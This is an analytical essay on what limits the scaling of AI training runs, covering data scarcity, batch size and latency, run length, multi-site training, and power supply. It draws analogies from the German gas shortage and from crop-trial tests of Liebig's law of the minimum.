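| Compute available, in FLOP | Equivalent balanced run, σ = 0.74 | Equivalent balanced run, σ = 0.57 |
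|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 5 × 10³⁰ | 1.0 × 10³⁰ | 3.4 × 10²⁹ |
| Unlimited | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁹ |

If a developer had enough power and chips for Epoch AI's headline run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the shortage of text would waste the equivalent of 12 to 23 percent of the compute, which is too little to justify stopping at 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for chips, the shortage would waste 80 to 93 percent, and the developer would gain far more from finding or making better data than from buying more chips.

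## How far extra compute, time or sites can relieve latency and local power limits

The steps of a training run must happen in sequence, because each batch of text goes through a model that the previous batch has adjusted. Extra chips can shorten each step by dividing the batch among them, but latency sets a minimum step time. Once steps reach that minimum, a run can finish sooner only if it takes fewer steps, which requires larger batches.

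### Steps against examples

Each batch gives an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would reduce the loss fastest. Small batches give noisy estimates, and averaging over more examples reduces the noise. Once the estimate is nearly exact, doubling the batch doubles the computation but hardly improves the parameter update.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, expressed this trade-off in a formula. If a run takes S steps and processes E examples to reach a given level of performance, then

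(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of steps needed with an unlimited batch size, and E_min is the number of examples needed with a very small one. The ratio E_min/S_min is the critical batch size.

| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to S_min | Examples, relative to E_min |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Compute is proportional to the number of examples, so the table shows how much extra compute is needed to reduce the number of steps. Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5 and multiplies compute by 1.8. Another tenfold increase in batch size cuts steps by a factor of only 1.8 and multiplies compute by 5.5. The number of steps cannot fall below S_min, however much compute is used.

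The formula can also be written as S_min/S + E_min/E = 1, which is an isoquant of a CES function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. Steps and examples are therefore slightly harder to substitute for each other than parameters and text, whose elasticity has been estimated experimentally at roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on eight tasks, from recognizing images to playing video games. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Power Lines* that it also fits language models fairly well, except at very small batch sizes, where it wrongly implies that a smaller batch always saves data. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the formula fails under current learning-rate schedules, which control how far the parameters move at each step. The table is therefore a better guide to the shape of the trade-off than to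 the exact figures for a particular run.

### How the critical batch size grows

Larger runs use more text. If the critical batch size never changed, the number of steps would grow in proportion to the text, and latency would soon become a problem.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, assumed that the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of training compute. They reasoned that the better a model is, the more examples it takes to detect its remaining errors. They also noted a competing estimate that the critical batch size grows as the cube root of compute.

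Measured growth rates fall between the two. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The critical batch size grew as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47 when they kept model size fixed, but hardly changed when they enlarged the model and kept the number of tokens fixed. Bergsma and colleagues used a different training method and found nearly the same exponent, 0.46. At 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens grows as the square root of compute, so the critical batch size would grow as compute to the power 0.23.

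Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the size at which a run needs 20 percent more data than the minimum, while Bergsma and colleagues define it as the size at which a run needs twice the minimum. By McCandlish and colleagues' formula, the second size is five times the first, so only the growth rates are comparable. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, studied the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of text and found that it grows a little faster than the critical batch size, with an exponent of 0.57.

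Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found a different pattern within a single run. They trained partly trained versions of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for another 2 billion tokens at each of several batch sizes. The largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss was close to zero at the start of training, grew quickly, and then leveled off at about 17 million tokens. A longer test might have given a higher figure, because the loss jumps when the batch size changes and takes time to recover.

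Developers can use this pattern to save steps with almost no downside. Merrill and colleagues started a run with small batches and doubled the batch size twice as training progressed. The 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly lower loss than the original with 43 percent fewer steps. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a larger run in which the batch size rose from about 1 million to 25 million tokens over 2 trillion tokens of training.

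Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether the leveling off is compatible with the growth that others measured across runs. The two patterns imply very different latency ceilings. The next table applies three assumptions to a nine-month run with a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, Epoch AI's estimate for a very large cluster.

| Batch size | Latency ceiling, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Stays at 17 million tokens | 1 × 10³⁰ |
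| Stays at 60 million tokens | 7 × 10³⁰ |
| Grows as Zhang and colleagues found | 2 × 10³³ |

The last figure requires batches of 2 billion tokens and is extrapolated from runs on at most about 25 billion tokens in total. But even the lowest ceiling is five times Epoch AI's headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so latency would not be the tightest limit on a nine-month run. Latency could be the tightest limit on a three-month run, because the lowest ceiling would then fall to just under 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

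A developer could also reduce latency by building models with fewer, wider layers. Zhang and colleagues found that deepening or widening a model had about the same effect on the critical batch size. Halving the number of layers at a given model size would nearly triple the latency ceiling. Researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little damage, but Epoch AI considers it far from clear that developers could train models without those layers from the start.

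Better training algorithms also help a little. *Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) needed 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than the standard optimizer, and that this advantage held or grew with larger batches.

### More chips for the same deadline

As training runs grow, moving data between and within chips slows them down long before latency makes them impossible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled this for three-month runs on hardware available in 2024. In their model, utilization began to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP, and runs beyond about 10³¹ FLOP were impossible. Specialized high-bandwidth connections moved the start of the decline to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

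When bandwidth limits a training run, a developer can still finish sooner by adding chips, but each added chip contributes less speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilization typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times the computing speed would take 22 to 32 times as many chips. Once latency is the limit, adding chips does not make the run any faster.

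More time is a much easier remedy. If batch size and the number of layers stay the same, a run three times as long can train a model three times as large on three times as much text, which takes nine times the compute. Epoch AI's research summary *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the limit for efficient three-month runs at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By this rule, a nine-month run without better connections could reach 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, almost the headline estimate.

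### How long to train

A longer run also needs fewer chips and less power at any one time. At the chip efficiency Epoch AI expects for 2030, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs 6.7 gigawatts for six months or 4.5 gigawatts for nine. Epoch AI thinks a single campus could supply up to 5 gigawatts, so extending the run by three months could make a second site unnecessary.

The disadvantage of a longer training run is that the developer must either release the model later or start earlier, with older chips and methods. This is the reason for the nine-month limit. Epoch AI's median estimate of the limit is 8.6 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

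A simple calculation gives the same median. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts training T years before it. The amount of computation grows with T, but progress during the run makes the chips and methods chosen at the start increasingly outdated. If progress has a continuous rate r, the value of the run is proportional to

T × e^(−rT)

which is greatest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year. Then r = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would be 5.7 months.

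Moderate departures from the best length reduce a run's value only slightly. In this model, a run half as long has 18 percent less value, and one twice as long has 26 percent less. The longer run would perform about 60 percent more operations than the 8.6-month run, even with its older chips. A forecaster who counts only FLOP would therefore see the longer run as an improvement, even though it would give the developer a worse model.

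Developers may stop lengthening their training runs before the runs reach nine months. In a forecast written with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI expects growth in training time to slow from 26–50% a year to 10–20%, because developers want to try new ideas quickly. It adds that developers might then let training compute grow more slowly instead of building larger clusters.

### Training at several sites

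Sites that share an ordinary training run must exchange updates after every step, but distance alone is a minor obstacle. Epoch AI calculates that synchronizing data centers around an 11,000-kilometer fiber loop would take 110 milliseconds, which would allow 240 million steps in 300 days. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens needs only 14 million steps.

The volume of data is harder to handle, but the sites can exchange it less often. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), each site trains its own copy of the model on different text for many steps. The sites then average their changes, use the average to update a shared model, and continue from there. If they synchronize every 100 steps instead of after every step, they exchange updates a hundredth as often.

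In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated the bandwidth needed to train a 405-billion-parameter model while keeping the chips computing at least half the time. Ordinary training needed 126.5 gigabits per second. Synchronizing every 100 steps reduced this to 2 gigabits per second.

Charles and colleagues also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, synchronizing every 30 steps. The table compares the loss with that of ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

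| Copies of the model | 35 million parameters | 2.4 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.7% | −0.1% | −0.2% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.1% | – |

Small differences in loss can take a lot of compute to make up. According to the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, making up for a loss 0.3 percent higher takes about 6 percent more compute, and making up for one 1.1 percent higher takes about 26 percent more. Using two sites therefore requires almost no extra compute, using four requires a little, and using eight requires a fairly large amount, at least for models of this size.

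The penalty may shrink further as models grow, but the evidence is mixed. The fitted curves imply that training with four copies overtakes ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters. In practice, it was still 0.2 percent worse at 4 billion and 0.3 percent worse at 10 billion. Synchronizing less often than every 30 steps also raised the loss, though by less for larger models.

DiLoCo also works well with larger batches. In Charles and colleagues' fit, the best batch size for eight copies is about twice that for one, so the run needs about half as many steps. However, the copies split each batch, so adding sites does not remove the limit on useful batch size.

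Dividing a run can also reduce the time lost to broken hardware. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds, and in ordinary training one failure can stop all of them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google method that lets groups of chips continue without waiting for slow or broken groups. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, a single group spent 40 percent of its time on useful work, even when it could carry on with fewer chips after a failure. The share rose to 80 percent with eight groups and 86 percent with 16. Doubling the useful time would more than offset needing 26 percent more compute, if both results hold at that scale. The real experiments used only about a thousand chips.

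Companies already train large models at more than one site. Google reportedly used several data centers for Gemini Ultra, a leading model of 2023, though the distance between them is unclear. Tests of infrequent synchronization have been much smaller. Charles and colleagues' 10-billion-parameter models each used about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and Epoch AI's headline run would use 17 million times as much.

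Independent groups also train models on scattered chips connected by the ordinary internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that these efforts are growing about 20-fold a year and could technically scale to the largest models, but that the groups are unlikely to assemble enough chips for such a run this decade. For large companies, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

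### A campus with too little power

Suppose a developer with a 3-gigawatt campus wants to complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At the efficiency expected for 2030, nine months of training would reach only 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Larger batches would not help, because they require more operations even though they reduce the number of steps.

Training for 13.5 months would provide enough operations. But to keep the same release date, the developer would have to start 4.5 months earlier. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the methods available then would be about 1.5 times less efficient, which would cancel the benefit of 1.5 times as much computation.

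A second site with 1.5 gigawatts would let the developer finish in nine months, and experiments so far suggest that splitting the run between two sites would not make the model worse. The developer would still need enough chips for both sites, and the second site would have to be somewhere with spare electricity, so this approach can overcome a local power shortage but not a national one.

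## Why inputs that are fixed this year can be replaced over five

A national power shortage ends when someone builds more generators or finds a way to use less electricity. Both take time, and so does replacing most other scarce inputs. An elasticity of substitution that suits a one-year forecast may therefore be far too low for a five-year one.

### Putty and clay

A company planning a glass factory can choose a furnace that burns gas, one that burns oil, or a more expensive one that needs less fuel. Once the furnace is built, the factory needs a fixed amount of the chosen fuel for each tonne of glass. Economists call such equipment putty-clay, because the company can shape it freely before building it but can hardly change it afterwards.

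Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe used this idea in a 1999 paper to explain why a country's energy use barely changes in the few years after energy prices rise, even though countries where energy has long been expensive use much less of it.

Suppose a tenth of all machines wear out each year, and the elasticity of substitution between energy and machinery is 0.5 when companies choose new ones. If the price of energy doubles, each new machine uses 29 percent less energy than the one it replaces.

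| Years after the price rise | Machines replaced | Fall in energy use | Elasticity an economist would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 50% | 15% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 100% | 29% | 0.5 |

AI hardware can adjust much faster because the total stock grows so quickly. If total computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, 60 percent of it is always less than a year old. With the same elasticity of 0.5 for new equipment, the measured elasticity would reach 0.28 after one year.

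That assumes companies can still change the equipment they are about to install, but they commit to a design when they order it. If delivery takes two years, a price rise today has little effect on what they install until the third year.

Putty-clay models describe a choice among existing designs, but research can also add new ones. In a 2021 paper using American data, John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson found almost no short-run substitution between energy and other inputs. They also found that energy-saving innovation rose sharply when oil prices jumped in the 1970s, which made energy much easier to replace in the long run. Economists call this directed innovation, because research shifts toward saving whatever has become scarce.

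A forecaster who adjusts Epoch AI's power ceiling for such innovation may count some of it twice, because the ceiling already includes yearly gains in chip efficiency, and some of those gains are a response to scarce power.

### The German gas debate

In early 2022 Germany got about 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia. On 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated that stopping Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent in the short run, compared with a fall of 4.5 percent in the pandemic year of 2020.

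Others expected a disaster. Two studies, one paid for by the trade union federation and one by a business association, predicted losses of about 12 percent. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany knowingly wanted to destroy its entire economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on "mathematical models that then don't really work".

Much of the fear was that a gas shortage would spread through supply chains. With less gas, factories would make less glass and therefore fewer bottles, and hospitals would run short of bottled medicine. If every step needs its inputs in fixed proportions, losing 20 percent of the gas cuts output by 20 percent all along the chain, even though gas accounts for only about 1 percent of national spending.

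*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) looks back on the debate. Moll and Schularick had helped write the original forecast, so they were partly judging their own work. The paper illustrates its argument with a CES function in which gas has a weight of 1 percent. In the table, the results for a 20 percent cut in gas come from the paper, except at σ = 0.1. The other figures are calculated with the same formula.

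| Cut in gas | Output loss at σ = 0 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% | 18% | 0.7% |

Raising σ from 0 to 0.05 reduces the loss from a 20 percent cut by a factor of seven. The benefit is much smaller for a 50 percent cut. It also depends on the weight. If gas had a weight of 2 percent, the loss from a 20 percent cut at σ = 0.05 would be 4.5 percent.

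In this formula, a difference of about 0.06 in σ accounts for nearly the whole public disagreement. For a 20 percent cut, a σ of about 0.08 gives a loss of 1 percent, about 0.05 gives 3 percent, and about 0.02 gives 12 percent. The comparison is rough because the forecasts came from more detailed models, but nobody could have measured σ precisely enough to settle the argument in advance.

Bachmann and colleagues also used a method that avoids choosing σ directly. If s is the share of national spending that goes to gas, and g is the change in the logarithm of the gas supply, then

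change in the logarithm of national spending ≈ s × g + ½ × (change in s) × g

When buyers can't replace gas, they bid up its price, and its share of all spending rises sharply. For a 30 percent cut, g is −0.36. If the share quadruples from 1.2 to 4.8 percent, the loss is about 1 percent. Even if the share rose to 20 percent, the loss would be only about 4 percent. A forecaster who predicts a much larger loss must therefore explain who would spend even more than that on gas.

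### What happened when the gas stopped

Russia cut deliveries sharply in June 2022 and closed its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Moll and colleagues found that between July and the following March, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its usual consumption. Extra gas from other countries, especially Norway, replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Consumption fell by 20 percent, and Germany also put more gas into storage than usual.

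German GDP grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. The share of spending on gas rose from about 1 percent to 4 percent, close to the fourfold increase in the earlier calculation.

Industry used 26 percent less gas, but industrial production declined only slightly. With fixed proportions, it would have fallen by 26 percent as well. Production in energy-intensive industries fell by close to 20 percent, but the losses didn't spread, partly because other companies could import the products they needed. BASF made much less ammonia in Germany and imported it from its plants abroad, including some in the United States, where gas was cheaper. Some glassmakers switched their furnaces from gas to oil.

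These results are hard to reconcile with fixed proportions for the economy as a whole. They are much weaker evidence for any particular value of σ, partly because the shortage was smaller than many had feared. Germany had 20 percent less gas, not 41 or 55 percent less, and most of the replacement for Russian gas was other gas. In a comment published with the paper, the economist James Hamilton pointed out that Germany also kept gas it would previously have exported. Its pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic meters a month, but its net imports fell by only about 2 billion.

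GDP figures also don't show what would have happened without the crisis. If the German economy would otherwise have grown by 3 percent, then zero growth was a 3 percent loss. Hamilton also objected that the simple CES calculation holds the amount of labor and capital in use constant. Recessions leave workers and factories idle, so the calculation assumes there is no recession. Moll and colleagues agree that leaving out such effects was probably the biggest gap in the original analysis, though the estimated cost was still no more than about 3.4 percent in later models that included them.

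Luck and preparation explain less of Germany's adjustment than one might expect. Mild weather accounted for about 13 percent of the fall in gas use in 2022. Germany also imported about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas between April and August, which gave it time to fill its storage. But it ended the winter with 160 terawatt-hours still stored, so it could probably have managed without those imports if nothing else had changed.

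An entire economy can also adjust in ways that a single factory can't, and a training run is more like a factory. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that companies with an elasticity of zero can together form an economy with an elasticity of one, because production shifts between them. At the conference where Moll and colleagues presented their paper, Benjamin Harris asked why a shortage of semiconductors had hurt car and electronics makers so much more than the loss of Russian gas hurt Germany. Germany could buy Norwegian gas instead, but a carmaker that needs a particular chip has no such substitute.

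The shortages in AI forecasts are also larger. Epoch AI's headline figure for power, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is only 22 percent of its median for chips, a shortage of almost four-fifths. An elasticity of σ = 0.05 would nearly offset a shortage of a fifth of Germany's gas, but it would help an AI developer little. With that elasticity and a weight of 1 percent on power, the German formula gives a largest run of about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

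### Paying more for electricity

Developers can get electricity from somewhere other than the grid. Patel argues that they will, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Owning and running an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, and doubling the price of power would raise that to $1.50.

AI companies have signed contracts to rent H100s for as much as $2.40 an hour. At that rent, an owner could pay eleven times the usual price for electricity and still break even.

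The same holds for generators. The most efficient gas plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt, while alternatives cost up to $3,500. For an H100 that needs 1.7 kilowatts, the difference is up to $3,400, or about 8 cents an hour over five years.

Only three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, but Patel tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generators of all kinds. Data centers can run on converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Orders from data centers already total hundreds of gigawatts, and Patel expects about half of the capacity added at the end of the decade to have its own power supply.

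The existing grid could also serve more data centers. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest days of summer, and much of it is idle for the rest of the year. Patel estimates that using batteries and backup plants to meet those peaks could free about 20 percent of the American grid, or roughly 200 gigawatts, although regulations make this difficult.

Even part of this would change Epoch AI's estimate. If on-site generators added 100 gigawatts to the 30 that Epoch AI expected for AI in 2030, and one developer's share stayed the same, the power ceiling would rise to about 10³⁰ FLOP, and chips would be scarcer than power.

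Labor could become the next limit. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, noted that about 5,000 people were working on a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 people, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel agreed that labor is a major constraint, but expects factories in Asia to assemble larger sections of data centers, leaving less work on site.

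### Waiting for equipment

A high price shows that developers want more generators, but not how soon they can get them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a June report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt American data center worth about $10 billion over its lifetime.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
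| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |

The model depends on many uncertain assumptions, and a 100-megawatt site is too small for the largest training runs. But the model supports Patel's view of prices. A company should be willing to pay at least twice as much for electricity if that lets it open a site a year earlier.

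Spending more can save only some of that time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that on-site power can save a year or more, but that American developers typically need one to two years to obtain it. Large turbines take two to three years or longer to arrive, and GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, is sold out through 2028. On-site generation works best for data centers of a few hundred megawatts. Supplying several gigawatts this way is harder, partly because contractors have little experience with it.

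A one-year delay in opening a data center costs an investor about 5 percent of the project's value, but a training run that must start before the opening cannot use the data center at all. A delay that investors can easily accept may therefore greatly change a forecast for a particular year.

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that such delays will get longer as AI companies grow. A company that needs a few hundred chips can rent them almost immediately, and one that needs tens of thousands can buy them in about six months. A company that needs more than that has to wait for new data centers, power plants and eventually chip factories. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait.

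Investors also tend to fund expansion in stages and wait for results before paying for the next stage, so longer construction times delay the later stages too. OpenAI's computing was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made its estimate. At that rate, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening delays would push that back to around 2035.

The size of this effect is very uncertain. Epoch AI acknowledged that the wait might grow only half as fast, and that xAI had built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when such projects usually take about two years. It also expected training runs to keep growing at their usual rate for another year or two. OpenAI has shown little sign of a slowdown so far, as its computing budget roughly tripled in 2026, but one year of spending is weak evidence of how long a trillion-dollar project would take.

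Developers can also order equipment before they run short, so long delivery times do the most harm when a shortage is unexpected. According to Patel, Google is spending a large part of its $180 billion capital budget on projects for later years, including deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

### Matching the elasticity to the date

The next table gives estimates of when a project begun at the end of 2026 could first contribute to a training run. The times for power come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and the times for chip factories come from Epoch AI.

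| Way to relieve a shortage | Time needed | Ready by the end of |
|---|---|---|
| On-site power | 1 to 2 years | 2027 or 2028 |
| Large gas turbines | 2 to 3 years or more | 2028, 2029 or later |
| More equipment in existing chip factories | About 2 years | 2028 |
| A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years | 2030 or 2031 |
| A new power plant on the American grid | About 5½ years | Mid-2032 |

For a run in 2027, developers will have to rely mostly on equipment they have already ordered, so it is reasonable to assume an elasticity near zero and take the smallest ceiling. By 2029 they can replace much of the missing grid power with their own generators, but they will still depend on existing chip factories. A forecast for 2029 should therefore treat power as more flexible than chips. By 2032 there is time to expand both power and chip production.

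The elasticity for a given year also falls as that year approaches. When Epoch AI made its forecast for 2030 in August 2024, developers had time to plan new power plants and chip factories, so limiting the power supply to what utilities expected was probably too strict. At the end of 2026, a developer planning a nine-month run that finishes in 2030 has just over three years to prepare, which is enough time to install generators but not to build a chip factory. A new forecast for 2030 should therefore allow less substitution than the original could have.

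## What crop trials found about the law of the minimum

Agronomists have argued for more than a century over whether a crop's yield depends only on its scarcest nutrient or whether more of another nutrient can partly make up for the shortage. In their trials, they give each plot a known mix of inputs and measure the harvest. These trials test substitution far more directly than anyone has managed for power and chips.

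### From Sprengel to Mitscherlich

Carl Sprengel, a German agronomist, described the law of the minimum in 1828 while explaining why salt sometimes failed as a fertilizer. Either the soil already had enough salt, or it lacked something else. If a plant needs 12 substances, he wrote, it will not grow when one is missing and will grow poorly when there is too little of one.

The chemist Justus von Liebig gave a more exact version in 1855, stating that yields rise in direct proportion to the nutrients supplied and that a soil already rich in a nutrient gains nothing from more of it. *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* (van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham, 1999) describes a long dispute between Sprengel and Liebig over Liebig's use of Sprengel's work without proper credit. Liebig was much more famous, and the law is usually named after him alone.

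In 1905 the botanist Frederick Blackman applied the same idea to rates, arguing that the slowest of the factors governing a process limits its speed. Four years later the soil scientist Eilhard Alfred Mitscherlich challenged Liebig's straight line. On Mitscherlich's curve, each equal dose of fertilizer closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the maximum yield, so if the first dose closes half the gap, the second closes half of what is left.

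### Three yield functions

Agricultural economists turned these ideas into formulas that they could fit to data. For yield Y, water W and nitrogen N, the von Liebig function is

Y = min(a₀ + a₁W, b₀ + b₁N, m)

Yield rises in a straight line with whichever input is scarcer, until it reaches a plateau m set by everything else, such as the crop variety. The main rivals were polynomials, of which the quadratic is the simplest:

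Y = c₀ + c₁W + c₂N + c₃W² + c₄N² + c₅WN

The third form, Mitscherlich–Baule, multiplies one Mitscherlich curve by another:

Y = m × (1 − e^(−k₁(W + w₀))) × (1 − e^(−k₂(N + n₀)))

Here w₀ and n₀ are the amounts already in the soil. Suppose a field has enough nitrogen for half the maximum yield and enough water for 90 percent of it. The von Liebig function gives a yield of 50 percent of the maximum, and more water would not increase it. The Mitscherlich–Baule function gives 45 percent, and more water could raise that to 50.

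| Function | Levels off | Allows substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Von Liebig | Yes | No |
| Quadratic | No, yield peaks and then falls | Yes |
| Mitscherlich–Baule | Yes | Yes, within limits |

A trial can therefore support a plateau without supporting Liebig's claim that nutrients cannot replace one another.

### Liebig against the polynomials

Researchers compared the von Liebig function and the quadratic using nonnested tests, because ordinary statistical tests require one formula to be a special case of the other, and neither of these is. They assumed that one formula was true, calculated how well the other should then fit, and rejected the first if the other fit much better than that. Then they swapped the two. This procedure can reject both formulas or neither.

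In *Testing a von Liebig Crop Response Function against Polynomial Specifications* (Ackello-Ogutu, Paris and Williams, 1985), tests on data from corn grown with different amounts of phosphorus and potassium tended to reject the quadratic and square-root polynomials but not the von Liebig function.

Grimm, Paris and Williams (1987), in *A von Liebig Model for Water and Nitrogen Crop Response*, extended the comparison to five crops, using trials from the western United States between 1969 and 1972. For each crop, they compared the von Liebig formula with the polynomial that the experiments' original analysts had chosen. The table shows the nitrogen recommendation from each formula, in pounds per acre. At the prices Grimm and colleagues used, the von Liebig recommendation is the same for maximum yield and maximum profit.

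| Crop | Polynomial, maximum yield | Polynomial, maximum profit | Von Liebig | Test rejects polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 296 | 254 | 140 | Yes |
| Corn silage | 269 | 182 | 120 | No |
| Wheat | 231 | 143 | 140 | Yes |
| Cotton | 242 | 118 | 105 | Yes |
| Sugar beets | 308 | 275 | 200 | No |

Their preferred test did not reject the von Liebig function for any crop. For corn, the fitted function in pounds per acre was

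Y = min(2,246 + 453W, 1,954 + 50.7N, 9,047)

with water in inches. With 10 inches of water, the most a farmer could harvest was about 6,800 pounds, and nitrogen beyond 95 pounds was wasted. The quadratic fitted to the same plots implies that going from 140 to 200 pounds of nitrogen would add another 920 pounds of corn.

Yet the two formulas fit the corn data almost equally well. The quadratic accounted for 93.5 percent of the variation in yield and the von Liebig function 94.9 percent. For silage, the polynomial fit slightly better. Even with 44 controlled plots, closeness of fit would have given a forecaster little basis for choosing between a minimum and a smooth function.

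### One corn experiment, two conclusions

Whether one nutrient can substitute for another was harder to settle. *A Comparison of Alternative Crop Response Models* (Frank, Beattie and Embleton, 1990) used data from a 1952 experiment in which Earl Heady and John Pesek grew corn with different amounts of nitrogen and phosphorus. Its tests favored the Mitscherlich–Baule function, which has a plateau and allows limited substitution, over the quadratic and von Liebig functions.

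Paris (1992), in *The von Liebig Hypothesis*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that Liebig was right after all. The difference was an extra candidate, which kept the minimum but replaced the straight lines with Mitscherlich curves:

Y = min[m(1 − k₁e^(−c₁N)), m(1 − k₂e^(−c₂P))]

where P is phosphorus. Chambers and Lichtenberg (1994), in *A Nonparametric Approach to the von Liebig-Paris Technology*, report that Paris's tests rejected the polynomials and the straight-line von Liebig function at the 1 percent significance level, and Mitscherlich–Baule at the 5 percent level. They did not reject the curved minimum.

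Frank and colleagues had good reason to reject Liebig's straight lines, but their comparison could not test those lines separately from his claim that nutrients cannot substitute for one another. The evidence against Mitscherlich–Baule was only moderately strong and came from a single experiment.

Chambers and Lichtenberg tried to avoid choosing a formula. They drew upper and lower boundaries around data from three years of corn trials in Maryland and found plateaus throughout, usually preceded by diminishing returns. The trials varied only nitrogen fertilizer, so they could not show whether another nutrient might replace nitrogen.

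### A direct test of the corner

If the minimum rule holds, isoquants have square corners, whatever the shape of the response to each nutrient. *A Strong Test of the von Liebig Hypothesis* (Berck, Geoghegan and Stohs, working paper 1998, journal article 2000) tested for those corners without assuming a particular response curve.

The data came from 12 wheat and corn experiments in the same collection that Grimm and colleagues used. Each experiment combined up to five levels of water with up to five of nitrogen, using 13 of the 25 possible pairs. If the law of the minimum holds, plots where water is scarcer should have equal yields, apart from chance, when they get the same water but different nitrogen. The same should be true of plots where nitrogen is scarcer when they get the same nitrogen but different water.

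The researchers did not know in advance which input was scarcer at each combination, so they listed all 82 patterns of equal and unequal yields that the law allows. For each pattern, they tested whether restricting the yields to it fit the data significantly worse than using the average yield for each of the 13 combinations.

In eight of the 12 experiments, none of the 82 patterns fit. One of the eight only just failed, with a test statistic of 21.5 against a cutoff of 21.0. Most failed by a wide margin, and the largest statistic was 85.8.

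These results are compatible with those of Grimm and colleagues, who asked whether the von Liebig function did better than a polynomial, since it could do better and still be wrong. The results also do not prove that water and nitrogen can substitute for each other. In every experiment, some patterns passed a second test, which looked for a consistent rise or fall in yield where the function predicts none. Some of the misfit could come from too much water or nitrogen harming the crop, which would also break the minimum rule.

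Even a small plot contains many plants, and land that looks uniform can vary a lot in how water moves through it. If different plants on one plot are short of different resources, the yield curve for the whole plot may not have a sharp corner.

### How sharp corners average into a curve

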